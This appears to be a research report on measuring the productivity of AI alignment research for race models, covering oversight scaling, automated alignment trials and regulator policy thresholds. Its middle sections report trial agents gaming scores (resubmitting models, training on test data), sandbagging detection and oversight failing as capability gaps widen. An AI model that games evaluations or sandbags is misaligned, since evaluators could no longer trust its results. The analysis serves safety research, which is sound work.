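The most direct measure of progress is how often each new model misbehaves, which developers publish in their own reports. The best example so far is OpenAI's finding that Astra drew half as many serious flags as its predecessor on the same replayed coding tasks. But this compares only two models, and OpenAI doesn't say how much safety work it did between them. In most other series, the tests changed between models, so the results aren't comparable unless the developer links the old tests to the new.

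Even with stable tests, a benchmark can track only a limited fall in a model's failure rate. For the research trial reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5 and 90 percent, so that a model could still improve on it. If that is taken as the working range of a test, the failure rate can fall from 95 to 10 percent, which is 3.2 halvings. Gan's scenario needs 5.8, so no single benchmark of this kind could measure progress over the whole race.

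Lower failure rates are also harder to measure. The next table uses the standard sample-size formula to show how many test cases each model needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting one halving of its failure rate.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Test cases for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 55 |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 430 |
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 4,700 |
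| 0.1 percent | 0.05 percent | 47,000 |

The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' trial average about 200 cases, enough to detect a halving of the failure rate only if it starts above roughly 20 percent. OpenAI's 54,000 replayed tasks could detect a halving from a starting rate of 0.1 percent. So as models become safer, only the developers have enough traffic to measure further progress, and they choose what to publish.

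The grader is a third source of drift. Many tests now use one AI model to judge the behaviour of another, and a new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Developers can check this by having both judges grade the same transcripts, which is easy if they have kept the transcripts.

### When the overseer falls behind

A test can also hold fixed the gap in ability between an AI and whoever checks its work. This avoids the problem that any absolute safety target becomes out of date, because a gap means the same thing for weak models as for strong ones. The gap is usually given in Elo points. If one player is $\Delta$ points below another, the standard formula for its chance of winning is

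$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

An overseer as strong as the AI wins half the time. An overseer 200 Elo points weaker wins 24 percent of the time, one 400 points weaker wins 9 percent, and one 600 points weaker wins 3 percent.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how oversight declines in four games between language models of different strength. When the overseer was 400 points behind in general ability, it succeeded in about half of the debates. In the other three games, which involved identifying liars, spotting sabotaged code and playing a wargame, it succeeded 9 to 14 percent of the time. Those rates are close to what the formula gives if general ability translates one for one into skill at the game. Oversight worked much better in debate, so the choice of oversight method matters a great deal.

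The UK AI Security Institute found a similar decline when it tried to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Monitors that read a small model's output became less accurate as the tasks got harder, while classifiers that read its internal activity held up well. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both methods became less accurate.

These results tell a race modeler how fast one kind of protection disappears if capabilities pull ahead of the trusted overseers. They don't track research effort over time, so they can't be used to estimate returns to research. Researchers could collect that data by rerunning the same games every year with the best oversight methods available, keeping the gap between model and overseer at 400 points, and recording how much work went into the methods. If success at spotting sabotaged code rose from 10 to 55 percent, the research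 would have halved the share of sabotage that gets through.

The overseers in such a series would have to get better at using the gap, not just become more capable. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two datasets common in oversight experiments, QuALITY and the science test GPQA, correlate with capability at 89 and 78 percent. A rising score on either is therefore weak evidence of better oversight.

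### Trials that record the effort

Controlled trials of alignment research record both effort and result. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten known failures:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- jailbreaks, prompt injection and privacy violations
- power seeking, reward hacking and social bias

For each failure, the researchers chose a small public model that showed it clearly. Four agents surveyed the published research, and then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. These five agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. It was averaged over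 three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark.

In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

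The trial's human participants were 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, and each researcher earned \$150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about \$130, excluding chips, while a human idea cost up to \$1,200.

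The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it is. Some agents tried to exploit this. Of the 39 cheating attempts detected among 1,601 methods, 26 were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

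Raising a model's score on one benchmark is much easier than fixing the underlying failure. When agents trained against a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71 percent of the gap on it but only 2 percent on a second benchmark, and the gap on a third widened by 12 percent. Three more teams each trained against a different jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods did no better on average than the untrained model on the benchmarks they hadn't trained on. If a developer had optimised for one public benchmark, its published scores would suggest excellent progress even if its model had not improved on others.

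The trial held capability fixed only loosely. A method failed the capability check only if a score dropped clearly outside its margin of error, a drop of about 11 to 13 points. All ten selected methods made their models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from a loss of capability that the check was too coarse to detect.

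In a smaller study, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, they had raised its alignment score on an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. They used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published recipes for public models use. But the audit covered only the same ten failures, and the agents optimised for it, while the company's training had to cover much more.

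Other trials of this kind are rare. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, in which agents improve models' general performance, not their safety, within a limited computing budget. Some agents trained on the test data or downloaded a model that someone else had already tuned. A trial's effort figures mean little if the organisers can't rule out these shortcuts.

### What a dose-response curve could show

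Chen and colleagues' longest runs come closest to a dose-response curve, which here would plot results against research effort. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in GLM-4-32B, and another twelve did the same with the larger Qwen2.5-72B. A score of 20 means roughly that the agents achieved a fifth of the possible improvement on each kind of harm. The table converts scores into halvings of the danger, using the crude assumption that a score is the percentage of danger removed.

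| Time | GLM score | Halvings | Qwen score | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 0.17 | 4.2 | 0.06 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 0.27 | 20.2 | 0.33 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 0.29 | 38.7 | 0.71 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 0.35 | 38.7 | 0.71 |

Between two hours and a week, cumulative effort doubled 6.4 times. The danger halved another 0.18 times on GLM and 0.64 times on Qwen, which gives an $r$ of about 0.03 and 0.10. Both are far below the software estimates.

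However, this counts only the agents' hours. The agents began with a survey of published research that took people years to produce. The 604 people on McAleese's list work about 1.2 million hours a year, compared with roughly 2,000 agent-hours in the GLM run. If we include just one year of their work, the run added 0.0024 doublings of cumulative effort and achieved 0.35 halvings, so $r$ is about 150.

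Neither figure is the $r$ of alignment research. The run started from a model to which nobody had applied the field's findings on these failures, so most of the gain probably came from applying them. The methods in the ten main runs support this. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used one approach that builds on published work, and on power seeking, 95 percent used variants of one standard technique.

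The curve measures the cost of giving a new model protection that the field already knows how to provide. Race models also need this estimate, to represent the cost of replacing the protection lost through Gan's term $d$. To measure new knowledge, a trial would have to start from a model trained with the best published method and record how much further the agents got.

The flattening may not hold for research in general either. The highest-scoring GLM method reached 48 instead of 21.6, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. For two of the ten failures, they also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard and found that most of the gain came from reaching the middle. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer and the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. They offer three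 explanations: models may run out of things to learn from the benchmarks, small models may be unable to absorb more, or returns may be logarithmic and only look flat. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations.

A better trial could vary the size of the team to estimate $\lambda$, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing with AI labour. Teams of one, five and 25 agents would each work on the same failure for 48 hours. Early results suggest that coordination matters. On sycophancy, five agents who could share results closed 23 percent of the gap, and five who couldn't closed 17 percent. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than those six points. Ten repeats of all three team sizes would cost about \$60,000 in agent time for one failure, excluding chips, which is cheap for a parameter that every race model needs.

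This $\lambda$ would apply to AI agents on tasks with a fast, reliable score. Human teams duplicate work differently, and the trial couldn't measure how, because its human researchers worked alone and only once. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when an AI works on its own for days. An experiment would then take days instead of half an hour, and each agent could try far fewer ideas.

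Such a trial couldn't measure the returns to research on failures that nobody has described yet, however much effort it used. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and someone has to notice a failure before writing a benchmark for it. A trial could include that step by hiding an unfamiliar failure in a model and timing how long different teams take to find it, fix it and show that the fix holds.

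## Fitting an estimate and using it in a race model

Controlled trials record both effort and results, but only over a few days and mostly with methods the field already had. For the field as a whole, a modeller has to pair effort and output series that different people collected for different reasons. The modeller chooses an output series, matches it to effort with a time lag, fits the production function, converts the result into the race model's unit, and reports a range. Most of this is arithmetic, but the conversion is not, because nobody has data linking any of these output series to the risk of a catastrophe.

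### One effort series, three kinds of output

The simplest effort series uses McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical safety staff, 21 percent a year. At that rate effort doubles every 3.6 years, and so does cumulative effort if the growth has gone on for long enough. The steady-growth formula then gives $r$ as the growth rate of output divided by $\ln 1.21$, which is about 0.19.

ETO's count of papers grew 33 percent a year, which gives an $r$ of 1.5. The number of conference papers in *Whose Safety?* roughly doubled every year, which gives an $r$ of 3.8.

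The number of problems still open matters more in a race model than the number solved, so output can be measured by how many times the open share of the 2016 list has halved. Under the loose rule, two of the five problems were solved in 10.3 years. The open share fell to three-fifths, or 0.74 of a halving, while effort doubled 2.8 times, so $r$ is 0.26. Under the strict rule $r$ is zero, and under the generous rule it is 0.82.

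One usable measure for behaviour is the time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. That time doubled 5.4 times in six months, while the field's staff grew by about a tenth, so $r$ is 39.

| Output series | Growth of output | $r$ if effort grows 21 percent a year | $r$ if effort grows 50 or 10 percent a year | What the fit mostly measures |
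|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's articles | 33 percent a year | 1.5 | 0.7 or 3.0 | how many people publish work that meets a broad definition |
| Conference papers | doubles every year | 3.8 | 1.8 or 7.6 | how fast researchers moved into the topic or adopted its label |
| Problems still open, loose rule | list halves every 14 years | 0.26 | 0.12 or 0.52 | the coder's rule and the choice of problems |
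| Time to find a jailbreak | doubles every five weeks | 39 | 18 or 78 | companies' investment in safeguards against one kind of harm |

The highest and lowest values in the middle column differ by a factor of 150. More data would not make them agree, because they are estimates of different things. Three of the four results fall inside the 0.03 to 37.5 range of Erdil and colleagues' vague prior, and the fourth is just outside it, so the prior alone would have been about as informative.

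Extrapolating a fit by a year can quickly reveal a mismatch between the output and effort series. If $r$ were 39, another year of 21 percent staff growth would multiply the time to find a jailbreak by about 1,800, from seven hours to 17 months of continuous work. The problem is the effort series. The companies that built the safeguards paid for them, and their spending may have grown far faster than the field's headcount. Headcount probably understates the growth in effort for papers too, since people outside McAleese's list wrote most of the new ones.

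### Choosing a lag

Research takes time to produce results, so a modeller should compare this year's output with effort from an earlier year. If effort has always grown at a constant rate, the lag doesn't affect $r$, because the growth rate is the same in every year.

If each team always had its present size, the field in McAleese's series had 154 people in 2020, 386 in 2022 and 604 in 2025. It grew 58 percent a year up to 2022 and 16 percent a year afterwards. If some output doubled every year from 2022 to 2024, $r$ is 4.6 with no lag between headcount and output, but 1.5 with a two-year lag, because the lagged estimate uses the faster growth from 2020 to 2022.

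A few yearly figures aren't enough to tell which lag is right, and the lag probably differs between outputs. A paper may appear within a year of the work, while a new training method may take longer to reach a released model. It is better to calculate $r$ with lags of zero, one and two years and report all three results.

### The step with no data behind it

A race model needs halvings of the danger. Let $q$ be the number of halvings that come with each doubling of the proxy. Then

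$$r_{\text{risk}} = q \times r_{\text{proxy}}$$

Nobody has measured $q$ for papers, solved problems or jailbreak times. Gan avoids the conversion by defining safety knowledge as the reduction in hazard it produces, but he says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in that unit.

The value of $q$ needed to match Gan's fitted pace of one halving every eight months varies widely between proxies. For ETO's articles, each doubling would have to come with 3.7 halvings of the danger. The figure is 1.4 for conference papers, 21 for the list of open problems, and 0.14 for jailbreak times. Some of these values sound more plausible than others, but that is a matter of intuition.

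The conversion is also the largest source of error. Suppose $q$ is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, effort grows by 10 to 50 percent a year, and the output is somewhere between ETO's articles and the conference papers. If the three errors are independent, the range for $r_{\text{risk}}$ spans a factor of about 140. Perfect data on effort and papers would reduce that factor only to 100.

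It would help to split the conversion into two steps. A lab could replay real tasks, count the cases of serious misbehaviour, and test how that count relates to changes in a benchmark score. Modellers would then need judgment only to relate that misbehaviour to a catastrophe. Risk estimates could also come from the assessors in the AI Futures Project's proposal, who would estimate each company's risk. If they published their estimates every month alongside the company's safety effort, modellers would have the first data series in the right unit, though it would still consist of judgments.

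### Asking experts

In structured expert judgment, several specialists separately answer the same precisely worded questions, usually giving a best guess and a range, and an analyst combines their answers by a rule fixed in advance. Engineers have used it for rare events such as reactor accidents, where there are too few failures on record to fit a curve.

"How productive is safety research?" is a poor question because it has no unit. A better one is:

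> Suppose that for the next year every alignment team has twice its planned staff and compute, and that AI capabilities advance on the same schedule as they otherwise would. What is the probability of an irreversible AI takeover during the takeoff period with this change, and without it?

Asking for both probabilities matters because an expert who thinks the whole field has a 10 percent chance of averting a disaster has not said how much the next hundred researchers would add. Dividing the 10 percent by today's headcount will usually overstate each one's contribution.

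To convert the answers, let $P_0$ be the risk without the change and $P_1$ the risk with it. The number of halvings is

$$\log_2 \frac{\ln(1-P_0)}{\ln(1-P_1)}$$

Doubling effort for one year, when effort has been growing 21 percent a year, raises cumulative effort at the end of the year by 17 percent, or 0.23 doublings, so dividing the number of halvings by 0.23 gives $r$. The three experts below are invented.

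| Expert | Risk without the change | Risk with it | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percent | 18 percent | 0.73 |
| B | 60 percent | 50 percent | 1.74 |
| C | 5 percent | 4.9 percent | 0.13 |

The pooled estimate depends on the pooling rule. The average of the three values of $r$ is 0.87 and their geometric mean is 0.55. If the analyst instead averages the probabilities first, the risk falls from 28.3 to 24.3 percent and $r$ comes out at 1.12, because the expert who sees the most danger dominates both averages. The geometric mean becomes zero if even one expert answers zero. For a race model it is better not to pool at this stage, but to run the model once for each expert and report how many of their estimates imply that safety research finishes in time.

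The conversion also assumes that twice the researchers learn twice as fast. If doubling effort makes research only 1.4 times as fast ($\lambda = 0.5$), an expected 10 percent cut in hazard implies an $r$ of 1.4 instead of 0.66. A second question can separate these cases by asking about the same number of extra researcher-years spread over four years. Experts who expect a much larger cut from the slower version believe that crowding is strong.

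Anchoring and rounding both distort the answers. People who have just seen a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, so a survey that mentions the AI Futures Project's example, where a cap lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, would probably collect many answers close to 40. Rounding is just as serious. An expert who starts at 20 percent and thinks in steps of five can answer 20 or 15 but nothing in between, and those answers correspond to an $r$ of 0 and 2.0. Asking "by what percentage would the risk fall?" allows finer answers.

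Selection bias is harder to fix. Suppose half the qualified people think $r$ is 1 and half think it is 0.1, and that 60 percent of the optimists reply but only 20 percent of the pessimists, many of whom have left the field. The average reply is then 0.78, while the average across all the qualified people is 0.55. The people who know most about alignment research also tend to depend on it for their salaries.

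Experts also read each other. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan cites a 2025 forecast by Greenblatt that matches the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The match is reassuring only to the extent that the two judgments are independent. Twenty experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent experts.

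Some versions of the method add questions whose answers the analyst will soon know, and give more weight to experts who do well on them. Here, experts could predict how often the next model will misbehave on a fixed set of tasks, or how long testers will need to break it. That would expose overconfidence. There is also no data on whether people who forecast next quarter's jailbreaks well are good at judging takeover risk.

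### A minimum productivity instead of an estimate

For some decisions, a lower limit on the productivity of safety research is enough. Gan considers a regulator who makes two promises before knowing how productive that research is. The first is that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The second is that no capability will arrive more than 12 months after its full-speed date, so that a rival can't overtake. He looks for the lowest productivity at which the regulator can keep both promises.

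With no protection, the model at the end of the takeoff would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers need to halve it about 5.8 times. They learn fastest if the lab gives them all its compute, which makes them 2.74 times as fast as usual. At the fitted productivity, each halving then takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, because the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12.

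If productivity is a fraction $a$ of the fitted value, they need $17.2/a$ months. When $a$ is below 0.57, this exceeds 30 months and no policy can keep both promises. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work doesn't help, because the bound already assumes that all resources go to safety research for the whole period.

A lab that did this would never build the final model, so passing the test is not enough. Gan describes a policy that works, which he calls learn-then-replay. For 12 months the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does no development. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development schedule, a year late, with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent stays in safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

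This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It needs more than the minimum productivity partly because development takes some compute, but mainly because moving to each stronger model adds hazard. In the scenario, this step hazard equals the hazard of use, so researchers need to halve the hazard once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a better policy would work.

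At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. Better evidence about productivity would reduce the loss from keeping the promises. A regulator who could rule out anything below the fitted value could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which lowers the loss to 4.1 percent.

In terms of halving time, the promises are impossible if the danger takes more than 14 months to halve at the usual 5 percent share of compute, and learn-then-replay works if it takes less than about 11.6 months. These limits change in Gan's own variations.

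| Version of the scenario | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Takeoff of 36 months instead of 18 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Research becomes three times as productive as models improve | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Only half of early knowledge still applies at the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

Each figure is a fraction of that version's own fitted productivity. In the last row, learn-then-replay fails even if the fit is exactly right. In the third row, the answer is unknown from 0.22 to 0.64, so the bounds are much less informative.

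### Thresholds that belong to one calibration

Checking a new productivity estimate against 0.57 and 0.69 can mislead. Suppose someone thinks the cap would lower the risk to 50 percent instead of 40. The fitted yield then falls from 0.086 to 0.060 a month, which is 0.70 of the old yield and seems to be slightly above the upper threshold.

But refitting the yield also changes the hazard functions. Gan constructs them so that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk after allowing for whatever the lab learns along the way. If the lab learns less, its models must have been less dangerous to begin with, or the total would exceed 75 percent. The final model's unprotected hazard drops from 2.82 to 1.77 a month. With the ceiling held at 0.0492, the thresholds become 0.73 and 0.89 of the new yield, so the new fit clears them with more room than the naive check suggested. For a capped risk of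 60 percent, the naive check says the lab needs 40 months and the refit says 31.5. Both exceed 30, but the second only just. (These are new calculations from Gan's equations.)

Whether the hazard functions are held fixed or rescaled can reverse a policy conclusion. In one version of the ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute into safety research. With productivity at half its fitted value and the hazard functions fixed, the full-speed risk rises to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. If the hazard functions are instead rescaled to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the same ceiling raises the risk to 81.6 percent, because the lab spends many more months with dangerous models. Fixed hazards suit someone who is unsure only about safety research, while rescaled hazards suit someone who is confident about the overall risk.

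The level of the full-speed risk matters less, but only if the ceiling changes in proportion to it. Gan lowers the ceiling this way, so he finds the same thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the thresholds would fall to about 0.35 and 0.46.

### Choosing a rule before the technology is known

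Gan's paper on allocating compute considers a regulator who fixes the shares for capability research, safety research and customers in advance, without knowing which of 13 versions of the safety technology is true. Some versions set productivity between a quarter and one and a half times the fitted value. Others let knowledge fade, make safety research scale with compute, or let the danger continue after the takeoff. The regulator chooses the shares with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how many percentage points higher the risk is than under the best fixed shares chosen with full knowledge.

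In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also advance capabilities, regret never exceeds 0.28 points. In the other three, the worst regret is between 4.8 and 8.4 points, depending on how much service customers can be asked to give up and how much compute they can use after the takeoff.

Without spillover, the regulator knows in advance when each capability will arrive and how much a rule will burden customers, because neither depends on how productive safety research is. The ranking of the rules with an acceptable burden also barely changes with that productivity. With spillover, safety compute speeds up development, so a rule burdens customers less than the regulator assumed, and an informed regulator would have required more safety. Gan tests only one size of spillover, in which each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute,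 so the result doesn't show how large a spillover has to be before it matters.

In this exercise, knowing about spillover is more useful than knowing about productivity. If customers can use all the compute that development frees, the worst regret at the baseline budget is 5.90 points. Knowing whether spillover exists would cut that to zero, while knowing whether productivity is weak would not reduce it.

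A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. With a quarter of the fitted productivity, the full-speed risk is 97.9 percent and the chosen rule lowers it only to 96.8 percent, but its regret is zero because no fixed rule does better. Gan also compares only rules with constant shares. At the fitted productivity, a customer-funded rule whose safety share starts high and then falls leaves a risk of 51.0 percent, against 57.7 percent for the best constant one. This difference of 6.7 points is slightly larger than the worst regret from not knowing about spillover and far larger than any regret without spillover.

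The two papers reach different conclusions about whether productivity matters because the regulator in each makes a different decision. Productivity strongly affects whether anyone can promise a ceiling, but has little effect on which split of compute is best for a fixed sacrifice by customers.

The same paper gives a rare figure for safety's share of compute. Anthropic estimates from best-effort labels that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If research took two-thirds of all compute, safety's share of the total would be about 4 percent, close to the 5 percent Gan assumes. The estimate covers only one week, so it doesn't show a trend.

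### How much depends on the exponential

In Gan's model, the hazard falls as $e^{-S}$ and safety ideas never get harder to find, so the sixth halving of the hazard takes as long as the first. He calibrates the model with one judgment about effort, that 12 months of ordinary research cut later danger 2.8-fold, and extrapolates from it to a 57-fold reduction. Any other curve through that point would fit the judgment equally well.

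The research production function supplies a family of such curves. With flat effort, the protection factor $A$ after $t$ months satisfies

$$A^{\beta} = 1 + \left(2.81^{\beta} - 1\right)\frac{t}{12}$$

and Gan's exponential is the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The table shows how long a 57-fold reduction takes for different values of $\beta$, again with all compute in safety research and learning 2.74 times as fast as usual.

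| $\beta$ | Each halving, compared with the one before | Months needed | Productivity below which no policy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 16 percent shorter | 12 | 0.41 |
| 0 (Gan) | the same | 17 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 19 percent longer | 26 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer | 43 | 1.42 |
| 1 | twice as long | 136 | 4.5 |

If each halving takes about 25 percent longer than the last, the promises cannot be kept even at the fitted productivity. This calculation is rough because it keeps the 57-fold requirement, which a full refit would change. But nobody has evidence on whether each of these halvings does take 25 percent longer, and a pace measured early in a field's life would look almost the same whether or not it does.

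The exponential form also implies that enough safety research can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. Meeting the ceiling requires cutting the hazard to 1.7 percent of its unprotected level, which would be impossible if 2 percent of the hazard were irremovable. If 1 percent were irremovable, the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.69. Jones's baseline assumes that half is irremovable.

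The 2.74 is another assumption about functional form. If extra compute didn't speed up safety research at all, 5.8 halvings of equal length would take 47 months. The promises would then fail at the fitted productivity unless each halving were more than a fifth shorter than the one before.

### Reporting the result

Researchers who publish an estimate should begin with a definition that someone else could apply, such as "ETO's count of safety articles doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of technical safety staff, with no lag," rather than "returns to alignment research are 1.5." They should also state which catastrophe the race model is about and, if the hazard functions were fitted to a total risk, whether they held those functions fixed or rescaled them.

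The range comes next, with the source of each part. For ETO's articles, uncertainty about staff growth alone gives $r$ a range of 0.7 to 3.0. The conversion $q$ should appear on a separate line with its own range, labeled "judgment", so that nobody mistakes the product for a measurement.

The sensitivity analysis should vary one assumption at a time and report the model's conclusion for each variation. The assumptions that have mattered most here are the output series, the lag, whether each halving is harder than the last, how much knowledge carries over to stronger models, and whether safety research also advances capabilities.

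The last step is to find the value at which the conclusion flips, and that value is often more useful than the estimate. The table gives these values for several conclusions in Gan's two papers.

| Conclusion | Productivity at which it flips, relative to Gan's fit |
|---|---|
| Some policy can keep the ceiling and the deadline | between 0.57 and 0.69 |
| Learn-then-replay works even if safety returns to its usual 5 percent share after the first year | 1.08 |
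| Extra safety compute should come partly from capability research, if customers can't use more than their usual share | 0.14 |
| Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety research lower the risk | between 0.01 and 0.25 |

As the capped risk falls from 60 to 30 percent, the implied productivity rises from 0.43 to 1.36 times Gan's fit. Anyone whose uncertainty is about that wide can accept the last two conclusions but can't settle the first two.

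Flip values can also be expressed in terms of the proxy. The ceiling can be met by the deadline only if the danger halves at least once every 14 months at the usual effort. The number of ETO's articles doubles about every 29 months, so each doubling would have to come with at least 2.1 halvings of the danger. This calculation doesn't need the growth rate of effort, because it assumes that effort stays on its trend. The model does need that rate, along with $\lambda$ and $r$, to predict what happens when a policy changes the effort.

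A complete entry for this case would give the definition, an $r$ of 1.5 with its range of 0.7 to 3.0, the lag, the assumed $q$, and the sentence "no policy keeps both promises unless $q$ is at least 2.1". Readers who disagree then know which number to dispute and can ask whether doubling the safety literature cuts the danger by three-quarters.
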